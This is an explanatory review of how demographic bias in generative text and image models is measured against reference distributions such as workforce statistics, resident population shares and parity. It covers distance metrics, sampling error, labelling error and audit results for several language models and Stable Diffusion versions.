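# Which reference distribution should generative models be measured against for demographic bias?

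## What are the people a model generates compared with?

Generative models produce text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. When a prompt asks for a person without giving their gender, race or age, the model usually supplies some of these anyway, and over many requests its choices may persistently favour some groups. Researchers call this demographic bias. To measure it, they compare the generated people with a reference distribution, which is a list of groups with a share for each. The shares might match those among people who do a given job or residents of a country, or they might be equal. Demographic bias matters in practice because pictures influence what viewers think is typical. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites user studies in which images changed people's beliefs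 about how groups are distributed in the real world.

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to create a CEO in the United States 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Chance is a poor explanation even for the lowest figure, since a fair coin lands heads 23 or more times in 30 tosses (77%) only about once in 380 attempts. Another language model read each text and recorded a gender only where explicit words such as "she" or "mother" indicated one, so the labels did not depend on guesses from names.

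Whether 77% is too many women depends on what share one thinks fiction should have, and the generated texts can't settle that. In 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, women were 33.0% of the country's 1.8 million chief executives. They were 49.8% of its residents, and an even split would make them 50.0%. The models' 77% is higher than all three figures, exceeding the workforce figure by 44 percentage points and the even split by 27. A model that wrote 45% women would have had too many by the workforce figure and too few by the other two. One may also hold that fiction need not match any particular share, and a reader who thinks stories have shown male executives for long enough might count even 77% as a success.

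### Underspecified prompts and output distributions

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) observe in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that any description of reasonable length omits much of what a picture has to show. For example, "a monkey cutting a cake" implies a knife or something like it without naming one, and "a man counting money in a car" doesn't specify the currency or which side the steering wheel is on. The image generator has to fill in these details, and Hutchinson and his co-authors warn that it may do so with social stereotypes. For demographic bias, an underspecified prompt is a request for a person or group that leaves gender, race, age or another demographic attribute open.

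A photographic portrait shows a skin colour and an approximate age even if the prompt doesn't ask for them, but a text can omit both. Zheng and colleagues tested prompts that left out all demographic attributes. For the typical combination of country, role and format, every model revealed a gender in all of its texts and never stated a race, religion or sexual orientation that matched an official category. English pronouns probably account for much of the difference. To study the other attributes, the researchers had to instruct the models to state them.

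Generation also involves chance. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually draws from them, and a typical image generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt can bring forth a different person each time. Repetition turns these draws into shares. Suppose *N* outputs from one prompt receive a gender label and *N*<sub>a</sub> of them receive the label *a*. The share of group *a* is then

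*q*(*a*) = *N*<sub>a</sub> / *N*,

and the full set of such shares is the output distribution. Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-BiasBench*, a set of tests for image generators, define it in much the same way. The label always comes from a classifier or a human viewer, because a generated figure has no identity of its own to consult. What the shares describe is perceived gender or perceived race.

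An output distribution estimated from few samples is imprecise. Jaiswal and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt from each of three open models and 15 per prompt from Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a model's long-run share of women were exactly half, the standard error from sampling would be 5 percentage points with 100 independent images and 13 with 15. The distribution also depends on the prompt's wording, so a model has no single share of women that holds for all prompts. In a preliminary run with one model, Zheng and colleagues found 68.4% women with English prompts and 43.2% with matched Chinese prompts.

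Bias in these outputs can only be identified by looking at many of them together. A portrait of Angela Merkel that shows a man is wrong because it doesn't resemble a real person. But "a CEO in the United States" refers to nobody in particular, so a woman, a man, a Korean American of 60 and a white Texan of 35 are all correct answers. Even the hundredth white man in a row is a correct answer when considered alone, so any complaint has to be about the whole set. A reference is needed because a group's share of that set is high or low only relative to its share of some other population or set.

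### Three families of reference

Many audits take their reference from official statistics, an approach Smith and colleagues call proportional representation. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), for example, cites earlier audits in which generated surgeons and physicians were disproportionately white men, and treats the distance from workforce demographics as evidence of a problem. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias as an attribute's share of the generated images minus its share in an "ideal" reference distribution. The everyday motive for using official statistics is accuracy, since someone illustrating an article on nursing may want the pictures to reflect who works as a nurse. The statistics are also published, so anyone can check them.

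"The statistics" could mean several sets of numbers, however. A workforce reference counts the people who now hold the occupation. A resident-population reference counts everyone who lives in the place, on the reasoning that an invented executive could be any of them. Even the workforce reference depends on who counts as a chief executive, which a user who types "CEO" has not specified. The 33.0% covers 1.8 million people, most of whom cannot be running large corporations. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) reports that women were 5% of chief executives in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, in 2018. The two figures are seven years apart, but change over that time is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

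A parity reference gives every category the same share, such as 50% each for two genders or 1/*k* each for *k* groups. It appeals because a prompt that mentions no group seems to offer no reason to favour one. Parity can also be used where no statistics exist. For example, one prompt used by Jaiswal and colleagues asks for a magazine cover with "the most beautiful person in the world", a category on which no labour office keeps figures. In the United States, parity nearly matches the resident population for gender, which can make the choice between them seem unimportant, but the two differ greatly for race. Non-Hispanic white people are 57.8% of residents in the eight-category census breakdown that Zheng and colleagues use, whereas equal shares would give them 12.5%.

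The remaining candidate is user intent, which is what the person prompting asked for or meant, including what the context implies. A picture's purpose often affects who the user expects to see in it. A designer preparing a recruitment poster may want a mixed group, whereas a novelist who needs an American boardroom in 1955 probably wants men. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system for image generators that lets the user pick equal shares, statistics for a chosen region, or a distribution of their own. A language model then rewrites the prompt into versions that name particular groups, and the system produces images from each version in the chosen proportions. Intent differs from the other two references because it determines who chooses the distribution, and the user may well choose workforce statistics or parity. Many users who want one picture of a doctor have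 no distribution in mind.

### References and targets

A reference is anything we compare the output distribution with. A target is a reference that somebody has decided the output ought to match. The same number can be both. Suppose women are 33.0% of chief executives and a model's share of women is 44 points higher. Concluding that the model should write fewer women requires the further premise that invented executives ought to resemble employed ones. Labour statistics cannot justify that premise, and both philosophers and engineers dispute what could.

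Google's image search is an older example of the same gap. Hellström and colleagues write that a search for "CEO" returned mostly men when few women led Fortune 500 companies, and that Google reportedly changed its algorithm to show a higher proportion of women. They describe this as preferring the world as it should be to the world as it is, so on their account mostly male results could be accurate and still be the wrong ones to show.

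Papers often switch from one role to the other. Jaiswal and colleagues first allow that the reference may be "uniform, real-world, or contextually expected", but a few pages later they describe a "perfectly fair" model as one that gives each group an equal share. They give no argument for this change, though it may be defensible. Smith and colleagues propose a vocabulary that would make such changes easier to spot. They reserve "bias" for a measured skew and "fairness" for a norm, and they point out that declaring a norm does not settle how close a model must come to it. A study can name 50% as its target and report that a model reached 42% without saying whether 42% is close enough. Most of the work they reviewed measures either a skew or the distance to a target, without a rule for acceptance. Nizam and Davis report how well the images match their declared target, but they do not claim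 that the target is the correct one, and they accept that people may reasonably disagree about it.

### Why fairness criteria for decisions do not settle the matter

Computer scientists had a large stock of fairness criteria before image generators became popular, and it is natural to hope that one of them picks the target. They developed these criteria for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, bail or a job. Take a software company to which 200 men and 50 women apply. One criterion demands equal acceptance rates:

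P(hired | woman) = P(hired | man).

If the company hires 10% of each group, it takes on 20 men and 5 women and satisfies the criterion exactly. Another criterion demands equal error rates. Among applicants who would have done the job well, for instance, the company should wrongly reject the same fraction of women as of men:

P(rejected | woman, capable) = P(rejected | man, capable).

Checking either condition requires real applicants whose gender is known before the decision. Checking the error rates also requires knowing which of them were capable.

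When a user asks a model for "a software engineer", gender first appears in the output. There are no male and female applicants whose rates could be compared, and because the engineer is invented, there is no correct answer against which to count errors. Zheng and colleagues go through thirteen standard criteria in this way and find that none yields a target distribution for generated people. One of them forbids a decision rule from using the protected attribute as an input. A model meets it trivially when the prompt contains no gender, even if it returns women 100% of the time.

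Applying equal acceptance rates to generated characters requires imagining a pool of applicants for the role, and choosing that pool amounts to choosing the reference distribution. If every US resident has the same chance of being selected, the expected shares are those of the resident population. If only working software engineers can apply, the expected shares are those of the software engineering workforce.

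"Demographic parity" has two meanings. In the literature on decisions, it means equal acceptance rates, which the company in the hiring example achieved even though 80% of its new recruits were men. Smith and colleagues, like many writers on image generation, use it to mean equal shares in the output, which those recruits did not have. Below, "parity" always means equal shares.

### What shares leave out

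These comparisons concern who appears when the prompt doesn't specify a demographic group. How a model portrays a group that the prompt names, for example whether "a Black doctor" appears in a shabbier clinic than "a white doctor", is a separate question with its own literature, as is whether images of different groups are equally well made. Portrayal matters here only because it limits what a count can show. A model could match any chosen reference for gender and still show every woman as young and smiling. Counting gender and race separately can also hide missing combinations. For example, a set of 50 white men and 50 Black women is evenly split by gender and between two races, but includes no Black men or white women.

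## How is the distance from a reference measured, and does the choice of reference change the verdict?

To audit a model for demographic bias, an auditor chooses prompts, generates many outputs from each, labels the people in them, computes each group's share and compares the shares with a reference. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) audited four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of downloadable image generators, this way. They combined 20 occupations with five wordings, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse", and generated 20 images from each combination with each version, 8,000 in all. The program DeepFace labelled every image "Man" or "Woman". For each occupation and version, Gupta and Brown then compared the share of women among the 100 images with US labour statistics.

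### Prompts and sampling error

Using several wordings makes the result depend less on any one phrase. In Gupta and Brown's images, the standard deviation of the share of men across wordings averaged 9.6 percentage points for the oldest model and 13.3 for the newest. Some of this variation is due to chance. With only 20 independent images per wording, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points when the long-run share is half, and less when it is close to 0% or 100%.

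For a share *q* estimated from *N* independent outputs, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *N*).

At a share of 50%, this gives a margin of plus or minus 22 points for 20 images, 9.8 points for 100 and 3.1 points for 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. If a model shows 41 women in 100 images of chief executives, its long-run share of women could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 51%, a range that includes both the 33.0% workforce reference and parity. In 16 of Gupta and Brown's 80 combinations of occupation and model, the result fell within 9.8 points of an even split, and they treat those results as indicative only. The true margins may be wider, because Gupta and Brown reused the same 20 random starting points across models and occupations. If a starting point tends to produce a man whatever the prompt, 100 images provide less information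 than 100 independent draws would.

A larger sample does not help when a prompt could refer to more than one statistical category. Gupta and Brown's prompt "cleaner" could mean janitors and building cleaners, who are about 29% female in the United States, or maids and housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89% female. They used a weighted average of 46%. A model that shows 20% women underrepresents them by all three references, but the gap is 9 points against the figure for janitors, 26 against the average and 69 against the figure for maids.

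### Labelling people who have no identity

Image audits usually label faces with a classifier, a program that sorts them into categories. Its accuracy is hard to check because a generated face has no true race or gender. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, a 2026 paper on images of groups, avoids this problem by using prompts such as "a group of three Black women", which supply the expected label for every face. On 1,832 such faces, the classifiers FairFace and CLIP matched the expected race 95% to 96% of the time and the expected gender more than 99% of the time, while DeepFace matched race 88% of the time and gender 93%. Results may be worse for prompts that don't specify demographics, since naming a race in the prompt may make it more obvious in the image.

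Human viewers also find race harder to judge than gender. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, coders agreed on the gender of every figure but on the race of only 68%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53 for race. The researchers dropped race from their analysis and suggested that many figures looked biracial or ambiguous, but a classifier would still have assigned those figures a label.

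Even an accurate classifier can misjudge a group's share, because the error depends on its accuracy for each class, as *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) points out. If the true share of women is *s*, and the classifier recognises a fraction *w* of women and *m* of men, it will report a share of

*sw* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*).

Suppose 5% of generated engineers look like women, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of the women and 95% of the men. It reports 9.5% women, half of whom are mislabelled men. Equal error rates for women and men pull the reported share towards 50%, making a skewed model look more balanced than it is. If the classifier instead recognises every woman but only 90% of men, it reports 14.5% women, although its accuracy averaged over the two classes is still 95%.

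In text, a label can rest on explicit words, as it did for the fictional CEOs. Zheng and colleagues used a program that had to support each label with a quoted passage about the main character, and clothing or nationality did not count as evidence. One of the researchers labeled 432 texts without seeing the program's labels. On average, 90.5% of the program's labels matched the researcher's (precision), and the program found 94.5% of the researcher's labels (recall). Only one person labeled the texts by hand, so this check does not show how far two careful readers would agree.

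Some figures receive no label, and most audits leave them out when computing shares. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024), a method for measuring variety in generated images, discards any answer that fits none of its categories. If 60 of 100 figures receive a gender label and 30 of those are women, the reported share of women is 50%, but the share among all 100 could be anything from 30% to 70%. An auditor who reports the number of unlabelled figures at least lets readers work out this range.

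In *Stable Bias*, an early audit of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid assigning identities to the people pictured. In one analysis, one program captioned each image and another answered a question about the person's appearance in a word or short phrase. About 98% of the captions contained a gendered word but only 46% of the answers did, and the researchers calculated the share of women from those alone. For DALL·E 2, the share was 20% from the captions and 22% from the answers. The two methods also agreed to within 3 percentage points for the other systems, so the exclusions seem to have made little difference here.

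Their main method grouped images by visual similarity instead of labeling each one by gender or race. They generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts, which combined 17 options for ethnicity, one of which was to leave it unspecified, with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or just "person". Another program turned each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar-looking people got similar numbers. The researchers sorted these embeddings into 24 clusters, then generated portraits for 146 professions and recorded which cluster each portrait resembled most. One cluster, made up largely of images from prompts for white men or for people of unspecified gender, was the closest match for 40.1% of the portraits.

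To compare the clusters with labour statistics, Luccioni and colleagues ranked the professions by their share of women and divided them into five equal bins. In the middle bin, women made up 47.1% of workers on average. For those professions, 32.2% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images and 6.0% of DALL·E 2's fell into clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms. The comparison is approximate because these clusters also contained images from prompts for non-binary people. Clustering spares the auditor from deciding whether a given portrait shows a woman, but the auditor still needs gender categories to choose which clusters to compare with the percentage of women in a workforce.

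### Gaps and distances

Let *p*(*a*) be the share of group *a* in the reference and *q*(*a*) its share in the output. The simplest measure is the percentage-point gap, *q*(*a*) − *p*(*a*), which is negative when the model shows too few of the group by that reference. With several groups there are several gaps, and total variation distance combines them:

TV = ½ Σ<sub>a</sub> |*q*(*a*) − *p*(*a*)|.

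Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and is the smallest fraction of the generated people whose group would have to change for the output to match the reference. With only two groups, it equals the gap between either group's share of the output and its share of the reference.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, *m*(*a*) = ½(*p*(*a*) + *q*(*a*)):

JSD = ½ Σ<sub>a</sub> *q*(*a*) log<sub>2</sub>(*q*(*a*)/*m*(*a*)) + ½ Σ<sub>a</sub> *p*(*a*) log<sub>2</sub>(*p*(*a*)/*m*(*a*)).

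With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no group. Small differences produce very small values, so a JSD of 0.02 can correspond to an obvious gap.

Suppose women make up 33% of the chief executives that model A generates and 50% of those that model B generates, in samples so large that sampling error hardly matters.

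| Reference | Model | Gap for women | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce, 33% women | A | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| Workforce, 33% women | B | +17 points | 0.17 | 0.022 |
| Parity, 50% women | A | −17 points | 0.17 | 0.022 |
| Parity, 50% women | B | 0 points | 0 | 0 |

Model A matches the workforce reference exactly and model B is 17 points off, but against parity the ranking reverses. A more refined formula cannot settle which model is better, because changing the reference swaps the two models' scores under both distances. Against the resident population (49.8% women), B is again an almost perfect match.

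Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, give an example with real images. They prompted models for an image of a programmer of the ENIAC, an early American computer whose six programmers were women. FairDiffusion, a method for evening out gender in Stable Diffusion's output, scored 0.03 against equal shares, where 0 is a perfect match. It scored 0.32 against the top 100 Google Images results for the same prompt, which mostly showed women. Unmodified Stable Diffusion scored 0.40 and 0.69 respectively, so FairDiffusion was closer to both references, but it nearly matched the first and clearly missed the second. Google's results are an odd stand-in for history, since the historical record supports a reference of 100% women.

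Total variation also limits how much labelling errors can distort the result. If a classifier mislabels 5% of the faces, the measured distance can be wrong by at most 0.05. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, a 2026 study of generated faces, reports that models' distances from its reference distributions range from 0.23 to 0.81 for race and from 0.40 to 0.67 for age. The classifier would have to mislabel nearly a quarter of the faces to account for even the smallest of these distances. A much lower error rate could account for a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between two models.

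Both distances change little when a model omits a group with a small share of the reference. In the census figures that Zheng and colleagues use, 0.68% of US residents are non-Hispanic American Indians or Alaska Natives. If a model never shows them, that category adds only 0.0034 to either distance. If the reference instead gives the eight census categories equal shares, the category adds 0.0625, about 18 times as much. An auditor who uses population shares and is concerned about small groups therefore has to check those groups separately.

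### Measures that contain parity

Some scores seem to need no reference because the formula already includes one. Gupta and Brown's "stereotype score" is the absolute difference between the percentage of men and 50. A model whose nurses were 87% women, as in the labour statistics they use, would score 37 for nurses even though its gap from the workforce would be zero.

Gupta and Brown report both kinds of measure for the same images, and only one shows progress. On the stereotype score, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (28.9) and the much newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (29.1) are almost the same. Compared with labour statistics, the older model's share of women is too low by 27.1 points on average and the newer one's by 20.4. The newer model shows more women in occupations where women are the majority, which brings it closer to the workforce but further from parity once the share of women passes 50%.

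Entropy contains parity in a less obvious way. It measures how evenly the outputs are spread over *k* categories, and Rassin and colleagues divide it by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1:

*H*<sub>norm</sub> = −Σ<sub>a</sub> *q*(*a*) log<sub>2</sub> *q*(*a*) / log<sub>2</sub> *k*.

The score is highest when every category has the same share. Model B therefore scores 1 and model A 0.915. A model with 67% women would also score 0.915, because entropy doesn't depend on which group is larger. Rassin and colleagues present the score as a measure of diversity and apply it to things such as cookie shapes, so they don't claim that equal shares are fair. Reading higher entropy as less bias is a problem because it assumes that they are. When Rassin and colleagues need a reference, they use total variation instead.

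*Generating the Modal Worker* compares the entropy of generated workers with that of actual workers in the same occupation. This removes the preference for equal shares and can reveal modal output, in which a model keeps returning the most common group. It still cannot detect a reversal, because an occupation that is 33% female in the statistics and 67% female in the output has the same entropy in both. The study also reports the share of the most common group, which is easier to interpret.

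A significance test against 50% also uses parity as its reference. Gupta and Brown use one to show that the 76.4% share of men across all their images is not due to chance. The choice of reference makes little difference here, because the workforce shares they list for the 20 occupations average 50.4% women. If the list had been mostly engineers and mechanics, the same test would have counted images that matched the workforce as biased.

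### Uniform shift and exaggeration

A gap for one occupation cannot show what kind of distortion produced it. A model may show more women in every job, or it may exaggerate, making mostly female jobs more female and mostly male jobs more male. To separate these patterns, *Generating the Modal Worker* fits a line through 41 occupations, with the real shares on one axis and the generated shares on the other. The regression works with odds, which prevents it from predicting shares below 0% or above 100%. If *p*<sub>j</sub> and *q*<sub>j</sub> are a group's real and generated shares in occupation *j*, and *m* is the group's median real share, one can write the relation as

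logit(*q*<sub>j</sub>) − logit(*m*) = α + β [logit(*p*<sub>j</sub>) − logit(*m*)],

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), the logarithm of the odds. A perfect match has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. A positive α means that the model shows too many of the group in a typical occupation, and when the slope is 1 this is a uniform shift. A slope above 1 means exaggeration, and one below 1 means that the generated occupations differ from one another less than the real ones do.

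If the median share is 50%, a model with α = 0 and β = 2 shows 94% women in an occupation that is 80% women, and 6% in one that is 20% women. A model with β = 1 and odds four times too high in every occupation also shows 94% in the first occupation, but 50% in the second. The two models therefore differ only in the mostly male occupation.

The method measures distance from labour statistics. A model that generated 50% women in every occupation would have a slope of 0, which *Generating the Modal Worker* classes as a reduction of stereotypes. Whether that result is good or bad depends on the target distribution. The study calls labour statistics a descriptive baseline rather than an ideal.

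### Missing combinations

When any of these measures is applied to gender and race separately, a model can pass while leaving out whole groups of people. The earlier set of 50 white men and 50 Black women can be compared with a reference of 25% each of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The total variation distance is 0 for gender and 0 for race, but 0.5 for the four combinations, because half of the set would have to change to match the reference.

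Jung and colleagues address this with multi-group proportional representation. It considers a whole collection *C* of functions, each of which assigns a number to a person according to their attributes, and looks for the one whose average differs most between output and reference:

MPR = sup<sub>c ∈ C</sub> |E<sub>output</sub>[*c*(*X*)] − E<sub>reference</sub>[*c*(*X*)]|.

Here *X* stands for a person's attributes, E for an average and "sup" for the largest value over the collection of functions. A simple function gives 1 to women and 0 to everyone else. A more complex one gives 1 to white men and Black women and 0 to everyone else. In the example, the more complex function averages 1 in the output and 0.5 in the reference, which shows that the output leaves out the half of the reference population who are neither white men nor Black women.

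The researchers tested existing corrections to Stable Diffusion on prompts for occupations such as chef, housekeeper and nurse. For gender alone, FairDiffusion lowered the score from 1.18 to 0.27, where lower is better. When the score also covered age and race, FairDiffusion lowered it only from 1.89 to 1.32. A model that Jung and colleagues trained to reduce this score reached 0.08 for gender and 0.25 for all three attributes. Despite the word "proportional", the reference in these tests was FairFace's collection of photographs rather than a population. FairFace's makers designed the collection to be balanced by gender, age and race, so a model scored well by producing something close to parity.

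Combining attributes also makes sampling harder. Jung and colleagues note that 27 attributes would define over 7 billion groups, far more than any audit could sample, so they restrict the collection of functions to make the problem manageable. Reference data for combinations may also be missing. The annual US labour statistics behind *Generating the Modal Worker* do not include the share of Black women in each occupation, for example, whereas equal shares can be calculated for any list of combinations.

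### AP-Bench: the same outputs against different references

Zheng and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much the reference matters. Their benchmark, AP-Bench, contains 51,840 short texts by six language models. The prompts covered six roles (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, CEO and cleaner) in 12 places: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Egypt, England and Wales, India, Indonesia, New Zealand, Nigeria, South Africa and the United States. Half of the texts were stories and half were character descriptions. In each format, one prompt mentioned no demographic attribute and the other required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Each model answered every combination 30 times.

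The main results come from the prompts that required the four attributes. Zheng and colleagues used the shares of the resident population as the target, arguing that a character placed in a country represents its public. Suitable statistics existed for race or ethnicity in five places, for religion in 11 and for sexual orientation in six. The overall score excluded gender. A cell is one attribute for one role, place and format, and the researchers kept only the 228 cells in which every model had at least 20 usable labels. They computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target in each cell and averaged the results so that the three attributes counted equally. They then repeated the calculation with equal shares for every category as the target, changing nothing else.

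| Model | Divergence from resident population | Divergence from equal shares | Mean absolute change per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.333 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.558 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.561 | 0.493 | 0.355 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.556 | 0.487 | 0.311 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.554 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.508 | 0.462 | 0.279 |

Divergences of 0.508 to 0.606 from the resident population are very large. A model whose chief executives were all women would score 0.46 against the workforce reference of 33% women. In terms of total variation, between 64% and 72% of the characters would have to change group to match the population. Small samples cannot explain this, because when Zheng and colleagues simulated models that matched the population exactly, with the same number of texts, 99% of the scores stayed below about 0.033. Unlabelled texts mattered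 more than sample size, at least for Claude Sonnet 5, where 29% of the labels for race or ethnicity fitted no census category. Its score could be anywhere from 0.499 to 0.609 depending on how the missing labels are filled in, but even the lowest value is large.

Sexual orientation contributed most, with divergences of 0.776 to 0.933, compared with 0.380 to 0.599 for race or ethnicity and 0.231 to 0.344 for religion. At least 94% of people in each of the six reference populations describe themselves as heterosexual, so divergences this high are possible only if, on average, less than about a quarter of each model's characters were heterosexual.

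Replacing the reference lowered every model's overall score by only 0.041 to 0.070, because many of the larger movements in individual cells, which averaged 0.279 to 0.355, cancelled out. The results for sexual orientation were closer to the equal-shares reference, because it gives three quarters of the total to non-heterosexual categories, while the results for religion were probably further from it. Zheng and colleagues also tried setting the maximum acceptable divergence for a cell at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Depending on the model and the limit, the new reference changed the classification of 12.8% to 40.0% of the cells, weighted as in the overall score, with changes in both directions.

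The ranking of the models changed much less. Gemini 3.5 Flash was closest to both references, the next three models kept their order, and only the two furthest from both, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max, swapped places. Which reference is right would therefore rarely matter to someone choosing between these six models on the overall score, though it often would to someone deciding whether a particular model represents religion acceptably in a particular country.

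In a smaller comparison, Zheng and colleagues used US stories from prompts that mentioned no demographic attribute and measured gender against both the resident population and the workforce. Averaged over the six roles, divergence was only slightly higher against the workforce, by 0.030 to 0.061 depending on the model. The changes for single roles were larger, averaging 0.139 to 0.166 in absolute value, but they partly cancelled out. Because the models wrote mostly women, their nurses were closer to the workforce than to the resident population, while their engineers were closer to the resident population.

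The main figures therefore describe what models write when a prompt tells them to state four attributes, which few ordinary requests do. The instruction may affect the choice. For instance, a model told to state a character's sexual orientation might pick one that seems worth mentioning. In a separate experiment with 6,480 texts, asking for one attribute at a time instead of all four changed the distributions considerably. The divergence between the two versions, averaged over race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, ranged from 0.111 to 0.233 depending on the model, and it reached 0.449 for religion in Qwen3.7-Max. When prompts left the attributes open, the gender divergence from the resident population ranged from 0.116 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.291 for GPT-5.6.

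## What do comparisons of generated images with population and labour statistics find?

Most audits find fewer women in generated images of workers than in labour statistics, but the shortfall varies widely between models, and some audits find no shortfall. Federico Bianchi and colleagues published an early comparison in 2023. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) summarises their finding that Stable Diffusion produced stereotypes of gender, race and class from simple prompts that mentioned no group. Bianchi's team also concluded that the images exaggerated existing disparities.

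Naik and Nushi tested DALL·E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion on several dozen occupations. They kept 50 images of people for each, had three crowd workers label every image, and compared the results with US labour statistics for 2022 and Google Image Search results from 2020. The share of women was within 5 percentage points of the labour statistics in only eight of 43 occupations for DALL·E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion. DALL·E 2 showed almost no women as chief executives or programmers, while Stable Diffusion showed too many women as pilots and police officers. The generated shares still correlated strongly with the real ones across occupations (0.84 and 0.87), so both models ranked the occupations roughly correctly by share of women.

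Image search results matched the labour statistics more closely than generated images did. Earlier researchers had found that a search for an occupation in which half the workers were women typically returned about 45% women. Naik and Nushi saw the generators as a step back from image search, but warned that matching the labour statistics would not make a model fair, because the real distributions are themselves biased. Likewise, every later audit of this kind can measure how far a model's images are from a given statistic, but that measurement is not a reason to adopt the statistic as the target.

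### Thirteen commercial models

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested image generators from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Software made by Aymara, Contreras's employer, wrote 75 prompts, each for a person in a different profession: 25 stereotypically male, 25 stereotypically female and 25 neither. Every model received each prompt once, which produced 965 images and ten refusals. A language model judged whether each image showed a man, and it agreed with a human rater on 135 of the 140 images that both examined.

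To get reference figures, Contreras asked four language models to find the percentage of men in each profession, in the United States and worldwide, and took the median of their answers. The table gives the percentage of men in both references, in all the images, and in the images from five of the image models.

| | Stereotypically male professions | Neither | Stereotypically female professions | All |
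|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81.1 | 49.8 | 17.0 | 49.3 |
| Global workforce | 84.5 | 52.8 | 19.7 | 52.3 |
| All 13 models | 93.0 | 68.3 | 22.5 | 61.0 |
| Recraft V3 | 100 | 96 | 24 | 73.3 |
| GPT Image 1 | 96 | 88 | 16 | 66.7 |
| Imagen 4 | 96 | 44 | 16 | 52.0 |
| Nova Canvas | 64 | 44 | 37.5 | 48.6 |
| Gen-4 | 96 | 40 | 4 | 46.7 |

On average, the models showed more men than the US workforce has in all three groups of professions. The excess was 18.5 points in professions without a strong stereotype, 11.9 points in stereotypically male professions, and 5.5 points in stereotypically female ones, where chance could explain it. Contreras writes that images of stereotypically female professions showed fewer men than the labour data, but the averages show more. Contreras also calls the overall pattern amplification of real-world imbalances, but a general excess of men doesn't clearly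 support that description.

Using global figures instead of US ones reduces each excess by about 3 points, which is enough to change the conclusion about a borderline model. Contreras also calculated how far each model's shares were from 50% in the two stereotyped groups, relative to the labour data. On this measure, Google's Imagen 4 Fast was 0.6% more skewed than the US workforce and 2.0% less skewed than the global one.

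The overall percentage of men is a poor guide to how a model depicts work. Runway's Gen-4 had the lowest overall percentage, within 4 points of an even split, but it showed men in 96% of the stereotypically male professions and 4% of the stereotypically female ones. Amazon's Nova Canvas was also near 50% overall and stayed much closer to 50% within each group, so it did best on Contreras's fairness score, which measures distance from parity. Compared with the US workforce, however, Nova Canvas showed 17 points too few men in stereotypically male professions and 20 too many in stereotypically female ones. Imagen 4 was off by 15 points and 1 point in the same groups, so on average it was closer to the workforce statistics.

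However, each model's figure for a group is based on about 25 images, so a result of 64% men could easily have been 10 or 15 points higher or lower. Each model also generated only one image per profession, so the audit can't be used to estimate what share of Imagen 4's surgeons, for example, are women. The totals for all 13 models are much more reliable.

### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown made 100 images of each occupation with each model, enough to compare individual occupations. The average shortfall of women against US labour statistics rose from 27.1 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 27.6 in version 2.1 and 31.2 in SDXL, then fell to 20.4 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest of the four. The largest gaps were in jobs done mostly by women. Women made up 31% of the hair stylists in SDXL's images, against 92% in the workforce, and 17% of the teachers in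 version 2.1's images, against 74%. Across the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown class as historically female, women average 81% of the workforce, but 57.6% of the images showed men.

The newest version did better in those ten occupations, with a shortfall of 26.0 points compared with 41.1 for version 1.5. It did no better in the other ten, where Gupta and Brown's averages imply a shortfall of about 15 points for the newest version and 13 for version 1.5. Some individual jobs also got worse. Men were 42% of the newest model's nurses and 35% of version 1.5's, but only 13% of US nurses are men. Among pilots, men were 98% of the newest model's images and 80% to 88% of the earlier versions', compared with 91% of the workforce. By that reference, the earlier models showed slightly too many women and the newest shows too few.

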